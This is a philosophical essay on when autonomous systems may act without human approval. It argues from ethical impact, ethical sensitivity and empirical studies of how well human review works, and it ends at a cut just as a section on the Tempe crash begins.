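# When Should Autonomous Systems Act Alone? Low Ethical Impact as a Ground for Autonomy

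## What do autonomy, ethical impact and ethical sensitivity mean?

Machine ethics, a field shared by philosophers and computer scientists, studies how machines ought to behave towards people and whether engineers can build moral standards into them. One practical question is which actions a machine may take by itself and which should wait until a person approves. One answer is that this depends on how much the machine's actions matter morally and how well the machine can recognize what matters.

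A spam filter moves mail that looks like advertising or fraud into a junk folder. A program in a welfare office compares claimants' records and stops the payments of anyone whose figures disagree. Most people would let the filter run unattended, but would want an official to look at the file before the welfare program cut anyone off. This can't be because the filter is cleverer or has a better grasp of right and wrong, since the welfare program may well be the more sophisticated of the two and neither program understands right and wrong at all.

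### Autonomy

In engineering, autonomy is the degree to which a system decides and acts without a human approving each step. In moral philosophy, the word suggests free will or values of one's own. Slavkovik (2022), in *Automating Moral Reasoning*, a tutorial for students of AI, introduces the engineering sense with familiar machines. An electric iron is useful only while a person holds it. A washing machine runs by itself, but only between loading and unloading. A lift needs no operator, but its makers fixed all its choices beforehand. Slavkovik calls systems autonomous only if they run for long periods without oversight and reason from what they sense.

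*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, proposes a more useful scale for AI agents, meaning software that takes actions in an environment such as a web browser. The scale grades an agent by the role that remains for the user. The essay describes how one agent, with the same model and tools, would produce the same research report at each of five levels of autonomy.

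At the lowest level of autonomy, the user is an operator who plans the work and chooses the sources. The agent suggests search queries or summarises a page on request, and does nothing without the user's agreement. A collaborator shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and the user rewrites it, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the agent's part at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does the work, asking for advice along the way. The user can pause it or send comments, but may be unable to take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action consequential enough to need approval. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

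The essay treats autonomy as a decision that developers make, separate from what the agent is able to do, because the agent itself doesn't change from one setting to the next. For example, nothing in the welfare program's software forces the office to let it cut payments unattended, and the office could start requiring an official's approval at any time.

The user's role is a better measure than task performance for deciding who ought to be watching a system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for such systems, reproduces a performance scale on which a system that does a single automated task has only "restricted" autonomy. That would put a spam filter at the bottom, even though nobody approves what it does with each message. However, the Knight essay allows the user to be another AI agent, so a program that asked other software for permission at every turn would be rated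 as having low autonomy even if no person were involved. Approval here therefore means approval by a human.

### Moor's four kinds of machine

A grade of autonomy does not describe whether ethics plays any part in how a machine works. The best-known scheme that does is by the philosopher James Moor of Dartmouth College, who distinguished four kinds of ethical agent.

Ethical-impact agents, the weakest kind, are machines whose actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended those effects. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, in Philosophy Now, gives as examples a digital watch that encourages its owner to be on time and the robots that ride racing camels in Qatar, which reduce the need to exploit children as jockeys. Implicit ethical agents behave acceptably because of how people designed them, without reasoning about ethics. *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine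 ethics* (Moor, 2006) gives cash machines and aircraft autopilots as examples.

Explicit ethical agents represent ethical considerations and reason with them when they choose. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a program by Anderson and Anderson that seems at least to aim at this. The program takes in pairs of actions from ethical dilemmas, with one action in each pair marked as more ethical. Whole numbers record how far each action involves harm, benefit or respect for a person's autonomy, and from these the program extracts a rule for preferring one action to another. Full ethical agents can make ethical judgements and justify them. According to the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), only humans currently count as full ethical agents, partly because they have consciousness, free will and intentionality.

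The borders between these kinds are disputed. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2017), in *Classifying the Autonomy and Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that the Andersons' program is not explicitly ethical by the standards of any actual moral theory, because inferring a principle from examples is not moral reasoning. They also object that Moor's kinds depend on a machine's inner workings. For example, a search engine that blocks sites on a fixed list looks implicitly ethical, while one that keeps its own changing list of suspicious features might be explicitly ethical, but nobody could tell the two apart by testing them from outside.

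A further problem, which matters more for the question of freedom, is that Moor's implicit kind includes machines that have very little in common. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues put robotic floor cleaners and lawnmowers in it, reasoning that their designers have removed their power to do significant harm. The autopilot belongs there too, though it can kill everyone on board. A floor cleaner is safe because it can't do much, while an autopilot's safety depends on how well engineers have constrained it. The formal version of Moor's scheme in the 2017 paper doesn't separate these cases either. Roughly, it counts a machine as implicit if every action the machine allows itself is in fact permissible and any other action would be a malfunction. A machine with no harmful actions available passes that test automatically.

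### Ethical sensitivity

*Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* criticises Moor's ladder as essentially one-dimensional. In their book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had already plotted machines on two axes, autonomy and sensitivity to values (or ethical sensitivity). Slavkovik notes that they never define the second term, and takes it to mean the ability to allow for other people's aims, preferences and constraints. More broadly, it is a system's ability to detect the morally relevant features of a situation and adjust its action to them. Both parts are necessary. A telephone system that detected distress in a caller's voice but carried on with its menu would have only the first.

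Sherwin Yu's article on Wallach in Yale Scientific gives the simplest cases. A hammer has no autonomy and no sensitivity. A thermostat is sensitive to temperature and has enough autonomy to turn on a furnace. Sensitivity to temperature is not ethical sensitivity, but the two are easy to confuse when the temperature matters to someone. In a frail tenant's flat in January it matters a great deal, and the thermostat tracks it without detecting that anyone lives there. Moor's autopilot would have more autonomy than the thermostat but hardly any more ethical sensitivity. It responds to altitude and heading but has no representation of the passengers, who are the reason these matter.

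Wallach and Allen use the term operational morality for machines that are low on both axes, where the moral significance of a machine's actions rests entirely with the people who design and use it. If a care robot does only a few things, its designers can foresee that a patient might refuse medicine and program a response. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, Wallach said the difficulty arises in open settings, where even the designers can no longer predict what a system will do. A machine in such a setting would need functional morality, a capacity to make moral judgements without direct instructions. Full moral agency is high on both axes, and Wallach plays it down as speculative.

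Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) therefore claim in *Why Machine Ethics?* that autonomy and sensitivity should develop together. A machine that gains only autonomy will run into situations nobody prepared it for and will be unable to recognise them. They compare such a machine to a toaster that catches fire. Nobody blames the toaster, and perhaps nobody should blame an autonomous system that does harm in ignorance, but being blameless does little to protect the people a complex machine might hurt. They propose building systems that can recognise possible harms and choose their actions accordingly.

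People disagree about whether any machine can do that. Even if the argument is right, applying it strictly would mean supervising the spam filter too, because the filter has plenty of autonomy and no ethical sensitivity.

### Ethical impact

The filter can be allowed to act alone because it can't do much damage. Ethical impact is how much a system's actions can harm, benefit or wrong people, and it has four components.

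Severity is how bad the result can be for one person. Allen and colleagues describe how Allen drove from Texas to California and tried to buy fuel with a credit card he had not used on the way. The card company's computer classified the purchase as suspicious and flagged his account. They grant that refusing someone a tank of fuel does not usually matter much morally, then ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a loved one a life-saving operation. The software might be much the same in both cases.

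Likelihood covers both the chance that the system errs and the chance that the error then hurts someone. A spam filter may misfile messages every day but rarely hurt anyone, because nearly all of those messages will be newsletters. When the welfare program wrongly stops a payment, someone almost always goes without money.

Software errors tend to affect many people, because a mistaken rule applies to everyone who fits it. For example, a caseworker's bad habit harms only the people in one caseload, but it would reach every claimant in the country if it were written into the software that handles their claims.

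Reversibility is whether anyone can correct an error, and how easily. Allen phoned the company, and an employee listened to his story and removed the flag. A user can still find a legitimate message in the junk folder, but not if the filter deletes suspect mail outright, even if its error rate is the same. The welfare office can repay the missing money, but it can't restore a tenancy that a claimant lost in the meantime.

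Multiplying severity by likelihood and by the number of people affected gives a rough figure for expected harm. The figure doesn't account for reversibility unless severity already includes it, and it can be higher for a million small annoyances than for one ruined life, a ranking many people would reject. It also leaves out wrongs that cause no visible injury. Allen and colleagues mention a search engine that collects legally private data without the searcher's knowledge. This wrongs the searcher, who may never suffer for it.

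The impact that matters for a machine's autonomy is the impact of the particular actions a person could have stopped. Moor's ethical-impact agents also include machines whose main effect comes from being used at all. Camel-riding robots, for example, spare children from riding whether or not a human approves each race, and *Implementations in Machine Ethics* describes a robot that puts a worker out of a job simply by doing its task. These effects may be large, but step-by-step approval would not change them, so they bear on whether to introduce the machine.

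Impact, in this sense, is a third variable that autonomy and sensitivity do not determine. The spam filter and the unattended welfare program have about the same autonomy and the same lack of sensitivity, but the welfare program can affect people far more seriously. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* likewise lists a system's autonomy separately from its ability to affect the surrounding world directly. A system can have high impact without having many abilities; the welfare program needs only the ability to stop a payment.

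Engineers relied on low ethical impact long before anyone plotted it as a variable. Charisi and colleagues observe that the intelligent machines of the past fifty years, such as industrial robots and household appliances, either worked in a space separate from people or could not damage their surroundings. Driverless cars meet neither condition. The Knight essay uses the same idea when it recommends the approver setting for work with many lower-stakes decisions. It also allows that developers might justify the observer setting in a closed environment, where consequences don't reach the outside world.

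### The four combinations

Leaving autonomy aside, as the thing to decide, impact and sensitivity give four combinations. "High" sensitivity here means high for a machine.

| | Low ethical sensitivity | High ethical sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| **Low impact** | A spam filter that moves mail to a junk folder | A writing assistant that flags hurtful wording in a draft, which the user can ignore |
| **High impact** | A program that stops welfare payments when records disagree | A home-care assistant that weighs a patient's refusal of medicine against the danger to health |

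The home-care assistant is the least certain entry. Misselhorn discusses the moral conflicts that a system caring for old people would face in *Artificial Moral Agents*, and it is an open question whether any machine handles them well enough to justify the entry.

Under this proposal, a low-impact system may act without a human approving each step, even if it cannot recognise the moral features of a case. A system is low-impact if its plausible errors are minor, have few effects and are easily undone. A system that can do serious harm and cannot recognise the moral features of a case needs a human to approve each step. Greater ethical sensitivity might justify giving a high-impact system more autonomy, but that would need a separate argument.

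Dyrkolbotn and two colleagues came close to this in 2017, when they suggested grading a piece of behaviour by the lower of two scores, one for ethical competence and one for autonomy. The spam filter and the welfare program would get the same grade, since both have almost no ethical competence. Their 2018 paper, *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, comes closer. They remark that an agent cannot act unethically if its actions have no ethical impact, which is most of the case for leaving the spam filter unsupervised. They also imagine a robotic floor cleaner whose manufacturer cannot guarantee that it will never push a toddler down the stairs. Because it cannot reason about toddlers on stairs, they want people to use it only under supervision. A year earlier they had listed robotic floor cleaners among the machines with no power to do significant harm, but the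 presence of a staircase and a small child moves the same appliance from the top row of the table to the bottom.

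## Why let a low-impact system act on its own?

A robotic floor cleaner can run unattended all afternoon in an empty flat with no stairs. People might defend this by saying that the cleaner can't do much damage, that its owner has better things to do than supervise it, that how she cleans her own floor is her business, or that cleaning a floor doesn't call for moral judgement. These arguments for autonomy rest on different premises and don't all apply to the same machines.

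### Small losses that can be undone

The argument from small losses assumes that the purpose of asking for approval is to prevent harm. A low-impact system's plausible errors do little harm and are easy to correct afterwards, so requiring approval in advance would prevent very little. It would also create work. A spam filter that asked before moving each message would make its user look at every piece of spam, which is the job she wanted to be rid of.

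Errors can be corrected afterwards only if somebody notices them in time. If a spam filter misfiles an invitation to Wednesday's party on Monday, a user who checks the junk folder on Friday can recover the message but will have missed the party. Being able to correct errors later is a reason to drop approval in advance, but not to drop all human checks. A low-impact system can do without what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a human in the loop, someone who approves each decision, but the user of a spam filter still needs a junk folder to look through, and the company that runs the filter should know how much legitimate mail ends up there.

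People have long acted on this argument. Charisi and colleagues point out that over the past fifty years, intelligent machines either worked in a segregated space or could not damage their surroundings. Both arrangements keep losses small. A factory robot may be strong enough to kill someone, so its owners fence off the space it works in, which engineers call its working envelope. A programmable washing machine can stand in a family kitchen because it could do little harm to the family.

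This precedent supports the claim that people can live for decades with machines that have plenty of autonomy and no ethical sensitivity, so long as something other than the machine's own judgement limits the damage. It also suggests that engineers can often design a system to have low impact. A factory doesn't have to teach a dangerous robot ethics if it can fence the robot off. Similarly, a mail company can limit the harm its filter does by letting it move messages but not delete them.

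It does not show that the machines were harmless, because Charisi and colleagues make the observation in passing, before discussing driverless cars, and give no accident figures. Their list also includes automated trains, which are high-impact machines. A fenced track separates a train from everyone except its passengers, but a crash could kill many of them. Good engineering protects those passengers, as it does with an aircraft autopilot. A safe record for automated trains would therefore be evidence that engineers can constrain a high-impact machine, but it would be little evidence about machines that can't do much harm.

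Physical separation gives little protection from software either. The welfare program may run on a server in a locked room and still cause a tenant to lose her home. For a program, the equivalent of the fence is a limit on what it can change, such as which records it can edit and how much money it can move.

### Scarce attention

A person can think carefully about only so many decisions in a day. Every request to approve something trivial uses up attention that would do more good in a serious case. According to the attention argument, reviewers should therefore let low-impact systems act without approval and concentrate on the cases that matter.

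A stronger version of the argument is that reviewing trivial requests also gets the reviewer into the habit of saying yes. Suppose an official in the welfare office approves three hundred changes of address every morning, along with one request to stop a payment. The weaker version says only that she reaches that request late or tired, while the stronger version says she approves it without reading it, as she did the requests before it.

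A shortage of human attention alone can't justify autonomy. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, gives the example of emergency vehicles that choose their own hospital and route. After a large accident, waiting for a person to approve each choice could slow down rescue and treatment. Human attention is very scarce there, but the choices are among the most serious a machine could make. If scarcity were enough, it would justify autonomy in the cases where people most want a check. The attention argument can help decide where to withdraw attention first, but the argument from small losses is needed to show that the unattended cases will be all right.

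The argument also assumes that human attention helps when it reaches a serious case. Researchers have tested this assumption in several ways.

### How well does human review work?

Prescribing software in hospitals provides something close to a natural test of the stronger version. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an unusual dose. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. Overriding it is equivalent to letting a proposed action go ahead.

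*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 observational studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of warnings. Pharmacists and physicians who later examined the overrides judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, so a high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that doctors dismissed warnings without thought. Doctors had often noted that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had already tolerated the drug.

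A high override rate can therefore mean that the warnings were poor. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers checked the medical records behind 382 medication alerts and found only 28 of them, or 7.3%, clinically relevant. They had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts may well be higher. Doctors also dismissed good warnings. All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked at harm from drugs recorded more of it after inappropriate overrides. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians who see enough false alarms could start overriding alerts out of habit and miss a true one. This is the stronger version of the attention argument, and people who approve the actions of AI agents may form the same habit.

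If the habit comes from too many pointless warnings, doctors should respond better to warnings that are rare and relevant. Some evidence suggests they do. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts, from 2020 to 2024, about giving common anti-inflammatory painkillers to patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors overrode 882 of the alerts (37%). They overrode 60% of those for patients with earlier use of such a drug on record, but only 37 of the other 949 (about 4%). Doctors who clicked without reading would be unlikely to produce that difference, although these doctors may have given too much weight to the patient's history.

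The number of alerts alone doesn't seem to determine how often physicians override them. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* describes a Saudi Arabian sample of 46,212 medication alerts in which physicians overrode only 21.86% in emergency care and under 30% elsewhere. None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to see many warnings or few, and the hospitals differed in other ways, so the studies make the stronger version plausible but don't prove it.

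Override rates also don't show whether involving a person improved the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined that question through a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier results. It combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Its measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, which makes results from different tasks comparable.

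People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, as an approver does. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of these experiments tested something like human review.

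People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. They guess that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

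A reviewer is probably most useful when she has information the system lacks. A welfare official, for example, can phone a claimant and learn that two records disagree because of a misspelt surname. She would probably add less by redoing the software's calculations.

However, an average score is a crude test of a safeguard because it counts every error equally. A reviewer who introduced errors into ten easy cases but prevented one disaster would lower the average and still be worth employing. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and researchers had created most of the tasks for study.

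A follow-up on newer systems, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find, screen and read experiments on generative AI. The agents extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, and by a wider margin than before (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, which they call a sanity check, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

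One of their findings fits the attention argument fairly well. Combinations of people and AI did better when the two took different parts of a job than when both worked on the same part. A person who leaves the low-impact steps to the machine and does the serious ones herself divides the job this way. But the finding is exploratory. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments where researchers had divided the work beforehand, and it found no statistically significant gain from doing so (g = 0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87).

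Neither analysis shows what kinds of error reviewers miss, but *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on this with 2,784 online workers. They checked greenhouse-gas figures from company reports against the original tables. The workers saw the figures attributed to an AI, but the researchers had prepared them by hand and planted mistakes. Workers caught 82% of the mistakes that involved a wrong digit or similar slip, about 77% of those where the number came from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise.

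Paying a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no real difference. Workers who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for workers who only had to say that a figure was wrong, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. Since every worker saw suggestions, the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes people would have made unaided. It does suggest that review is good at catching slips but poor at catching errors of understanding. In a welfare case, the program might make a slip by misreading a payslip, or an error of understanding by applying a rule to someone it doesn't cover.

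Online workers have little reason to care about a stranger's emissions table, and experts doing their own jobs might be more careful. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Most of the nine used online workers, who judged, for example, whether a criminal would reoffend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

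A system's wrong suggestions can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers gave correct ratings 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The product was a simulation, so these figures don't apply directly to a clinic.

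In a randomised trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors whose consultations had a chatbot's help with the notes of doctors without it. A text classifier scored 0.57 at telling the two apart, close to guessing, which offers some reassurance that the doctors didn't simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. However, a doctor who writes her own notes can still miss a machine's mistake.

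Governments rely on human review for much more serious matters than spam. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for it, including laws and guidance documents. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green then reviewed existing research on how people use algorithms, without calculating a pooled effect size, and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies call for.

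Some of the failures came from deferring to the machine too much. Police in London judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Other failures came from overruling the machine badly. American judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's suggestion can help. Green's evidence stops in 2021, but later experiments give little reason to be much more optimistic.

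All this supports the attention argument only up to a point. It is a fair reason not to waste review on low-impact systems, but review doesn't become reliable just because a decision is serious. If the official in the welfare office overlooks misapplied rules, she will also miss some in the file of a tenant about to lose her home. Her signature alone can't make a dangerous program acceptable. Green argues that requiring human review gives a false sense of security, and that an agency that can't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. Before an agency adopted an algorithm, Green would require it to publish its reasons, with evidence that the planned human review works, and win public approval.

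Serious review also takes time. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, points out that to find an error in a machine's analysis, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently, which uses up the time the machine was supposed to save. So the attention argument works only if the attention freed from trivial cases goes to serious ones. An office that lets software handle changes of address and then dismisses half its staff can't defend its decision with this argument.

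### Delegating one's own affairs

People often delegate minor decisions. Someone might let a friend order for her in a restaurant, or let a shop choose a substitute when her usual tea is out of stock. The delegation argument is that she may also leave such decisions to a machine. It assumes that adults are entitled to run their own minor affairs, even badly, and that this includes letting someone or something else run them. If a system's errors fall on the person who chose to use it, a rule requiring her to approve each step would restrict her without protecting anyone else.

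Unlike the argument from small losses, this one doesn't depend on how often the machine gets things wrong. A person may let an app pick her music every morning even if it often picks badly. She is equally entitled to turn off her mail filter and sort the mail herself. The argument therefore doesn't justify a company in switching on an autonomous feature without asking, even a harmless one.

The argument from delegation applies only when people delegate their own affairs. The welfare office can't appeal to it, because the payments matter to the claimants and aren't the official's to hand over to a program. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) raises a related complaint, that discussion of human oversight tends to centre on whether the judge, doctor or caseworker using an AI system exercises sound judgement. It also matters whether the person subject to the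 decision has room to understand, question and reshape it, and a caseworker's willingness to delegate doesn't give them that room.

Many everyday systems affect other people as well as their users. A scheduling assistant that declines invitations for its user also affects the people who sent them, and a spam filter affects anyone whose message it misfiles. Asking all of these people for consent would be silly only because they stand to lose so little, so the case for autonomy here still depends on the argument from small losses.

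The decisions also have to be minor. A person's savings are her own affair, and perhaps she may let a program invest them unattended. But justifying that would require a stronger claim than the one about tea and music, because the money might be gone by the time she wanted to take back control.

### Choices that need no moral judgement

Someone who stacks supermarket shelves needs no training in medical ethics, because the job never involves decisions about anyone's treatment. Similarly, a machine needs moral judgement only for choices where something morally important depends on which option it takes. If none of its options has serious moral consequences, it doesn't face such choices, and a complete lack of moral judgement doesn't make it less suited to that job.

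Charisi and colleagues mention a puzzle called Cake or Death, in which a machine cannot determine whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake. No human would hesitate, but a machine has no common sense unless somebody builds it in. Engineers could try to supply the missing judgement, or they could give the machine an oven and no means of killing people. On this argument, the second option is better whenever the job allows it. Even then, a cake containing nuts could seriously harm a guest with an allergy, and somebody has to consider that risk because the machine would not recognise it.

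The argument is weak where it assumes that the machine will never face a serious moral choice, because a machine without ethical sensitivity can't alert anyone when it does. Nallur, like Wallach and Allen, wants autonomous machines to have some ethics of their own because designers can't foresee every situation. Nallur's examples range from traffic lights that adjust their own timing to hospital systems that recommend a treatment.

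Nallur is surely right that moral questions come up for the hospital system, but the argument was never meant to cover it. A traffic light ordinarily affects only who waits a little longer, but if it shortens the pedestrian phase while an old man is halfway across the road, it puts him in danger without detecting it. A designer can deal with this by fixing a minimum crossing time that the software can't reduce, which lets the man get across without giving the light any ethics of its own.

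This solution works only for problems a designer has thought of, so the argument is much stronger for machines in closed settings. Charisi and colleagues observe that explicit ethical rules suit limited domains, where designers can predict the context and verify the system before anyone uses it. These conditions also make it easier to show that a machine will need hardly any ethical rules. In more open settings, people may say that a machine faces no serious moral choices only because nobody has come across one yet.

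### Is a small wrong still a wrong?

If a shop's checkout software overcharges a customer by twenty pence, the shop has wronged her, and the small amount doesn't excuse it. Someone might think the arguments above excuse wrongs merely because they are small.

If an automated till overcharges a customer by twenty pence, she is entitled to her money back and perhaps an apology, however the mistake came about. It doesn't follow that an employee should have approved the price before the till charged it. Shops don't post a second cashier at each staffed till to check the first, and nobody takes this to mean that cashiers may overcharge people.

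The objection is right that a wrong can be much more serious than the loss it causes. If a spam filter junked messages because the senders' names sounded foreign, each sender might lose next to nothing, but all of them would have a serious complaint. Such a filter isn't a low-impact system. But asking the user to approve each message would be a poor remedy, since she would see the messages one at a time and might never notice the pattern. The company would have to look for the pattern across many users and change the filter, as it would for small harms that add up.

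The arguments also don't excuse a shop that discovers the overcharging and leaves it alone, because they apply to errors, and overcharging that the shop knowingly allows is no longer an error.

### Does harmless autonomy need a justification?

Another objection is that low stakes are no reason to let a machine act alone. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of an American workshop series chaired by the engineer Ufuk Topcu, lists as a major finding that "No good can come from autonomy without proper assurance". Assurance here means well-founded confidence that a system will behave acceptably. On this view, anyone who wants a machine to act alone should make a positive case for it, however little is at stake.

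Much of this is right. Anyone who wants to leave a system unsupervised should be able to say what its plausible errors are and why they would be minor where it will work, rather than presume that it is low-impact. The workshop report adds that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. For the floor cleaner, that context might be the empty flat but not the house with a toddler.

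Harmlessness alone is not a reason to let a system act on its own. A program that rearranged the icons on someone's screen every night would do no lasting damage, but there would still be no reason to let it. People who use low-impact systems usually do have a reason, such as saving work or avoiding something they would rather not deal with themselves. Even a modest benefit like this can justify letting the system act alone, because it can do so little harm.

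The objection goes too far when it assumes that human approval needs no justification. Approval takes people's time, and the hospital studies suggest that needless requests may make them worse at answering the important ones. The workshop report itself warns that governments could stifle innovation by requiring too much assurance. For a spam filter, a trial on old mail and a searchable junk folder would probably be enough. Requiring a safety case as thorough as an autopilot's would have kept spam filters out of use and left people to sort spam by hand.

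## Why withhold autonomy from a high-impact system with little ethical sensitivity?

The program that stops welfare payments has no more ethical sensitivity than a spam filter, but it can do far more damage. The argument for keeping a person in charge of it has four steps:

1. Many important norms are vague, and what they require depends on the context.
2. A system with little ethical sensitivity can't tell when the rule it follows no longer fits the norm behind it.
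3. If the system has a high impact, following the rule in such a case can do grave harm, which nobody may be able to undo.
4. Someone who can recognise the exception must therefore be able to intervene before the harm happens.

### Rules and their exceptions

Engineers have to replace the norm of taking reasonable care near pedestrians with a rule that a car can compute, such as slowing down whenever it classifies an object ahead as a pedestrian. The rule and the norm require the same thing in most situations, but they differ when something matters that the engineers didn't think of or couldn't measure.

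Even simple traffic rules have exceptions. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, mention a car that drives briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. Keeping to the correct side is a good rule, but it exists to prevent crashes, and a driver who followed it in that situation would have misunderstood its purpose.

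Engineers would find it hard to list the exceptions in advance, because almost any new piece of information might change what someone ought to do, making it hard to say which facts a machine may ignore. Misselhorn discusses this difficulty, which philosophers call the frame problem. The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons conclude that no set of exceptionless general principles could capture all of morality. They accept that principles could capture part of it, and that part might be enough for a machine with a narrow job.

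Misselhorn also gives an example of a sensible rule going badly wrong. A car has a built-in breathalyser that keeps the engine off if it detects alcohol. A woman has had a couple of drinks at home when her partner becomes violent, and she tries to escape by car. The device correctly detects alcohol, but nothing it measures could distinguish her from someone driving home from a bar. An override button would let her get away, but every drunk driver could press it too. Letting her leave while still stopping them would take someone who can tell the two cases apart.

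Programming a machine to detect unfamiliar situations and hand them over to a person would help only when its sensors register something unusual. The breathalyser's reading is ordinary. The case is exceptional because of the violence, which the device doesn't measure, so it would not hand the decision over.

The argument is weaker for rules that people want applied without exception. Fisher and colleagues note that German law, when they wrote, did not let drivers break the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation, on the ground that nobody should endanger one person to save another. A car would not need to recognise emergencies to follow that rule correctly. The argument is strongest for norms that depend on words like "reasonable", "fair" or "necessary".

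The argument also requires a supervisor who is able to intervene, not just one who is present. She needs enough time, knowledge the system lacks and the authority to overrule it. Misselhorn doubts that people can watch a machine for long periods and still decide within seconds, or that they can reasonably question it when all their information comes from it. The experiments on human review raise similar doubts. Where nobody could intervene in time, the argument supports giving the job to a person or not using the machine at all.

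### Are some decisions undelegable?

People sometimes also argue that some decisions, above all decisions to kill, shouldn't be left to a machine however well it performs. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2019) separates this objection from worries about risk. Chesterman argues that the main problem with driverless cars is managing the risks of a new technology, while with autonomous weapons people also ask whether anyone may ever delegate a decision to kill.

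Evidence of a machine's accuracy can address only one of the two concerns. If the problem is that a machine misses exceptions, one that missed fewer than people do would be an improvement. But someone who thinks killing should never be delegated to a machine could accept that a weapon would make fewer mistakes than soldiers and still object to it.

Misselhorn notes that some people want to leave moral decisions in war to machines because machines don't act out of fear or self-interest and can respond in fractions of a second. Misselhorn also considers an opposing argument in the spirit of Kant. On this view, morality is a practice between agents who set their own ends and can give each other reasons. A machine can't really take part in that practice, so handing moral decisions to it violates the practice, however often it happens.

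Programming a machine also turns individual choices into policy. In an emergency, a driver might save a child rather than an old man. Misselhorn argues that a law requiring every car to do the same would seem to be age discrimination. Having the car pick at random would be no better, because it would not properly respect the unique value of each life. Somebody would have to specify in advance whom the car should hit in an unavoidable collision, which Misselhorn compares to defining legitimate targets for a weapon. Misselhorn's guideline is that artificial systems should not decide whether humans live or die.

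The Kantian argument is hard to confine to killing. A care robot makes a kind of moral decision when it reminds a patient yet again to take her medicine, and Misselhorn would allow care systems that adapt to the patient's own values. If the argument applies only to killing, killing must differ in some further way, perhaps because the victim can never demand an explanation afterwards. Critics can also point out that if a machine would kill fewer civilians, refusing to use it would mean more civilian deaths. Anyone who thinks killing should never be delegated to a machine has to accept those deaths, and performance data cannot settle whether they should.

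Most high-impact systems never face a decision to kill, so the claim about killing doesn't apply to them. The argument about exceptions does apply to two of the best-documented failures of such systems, one involving a car that didn't respond properly to a woman in the road and the other a government program that failed even though its arithmetic was correct.

### The Tempe crash

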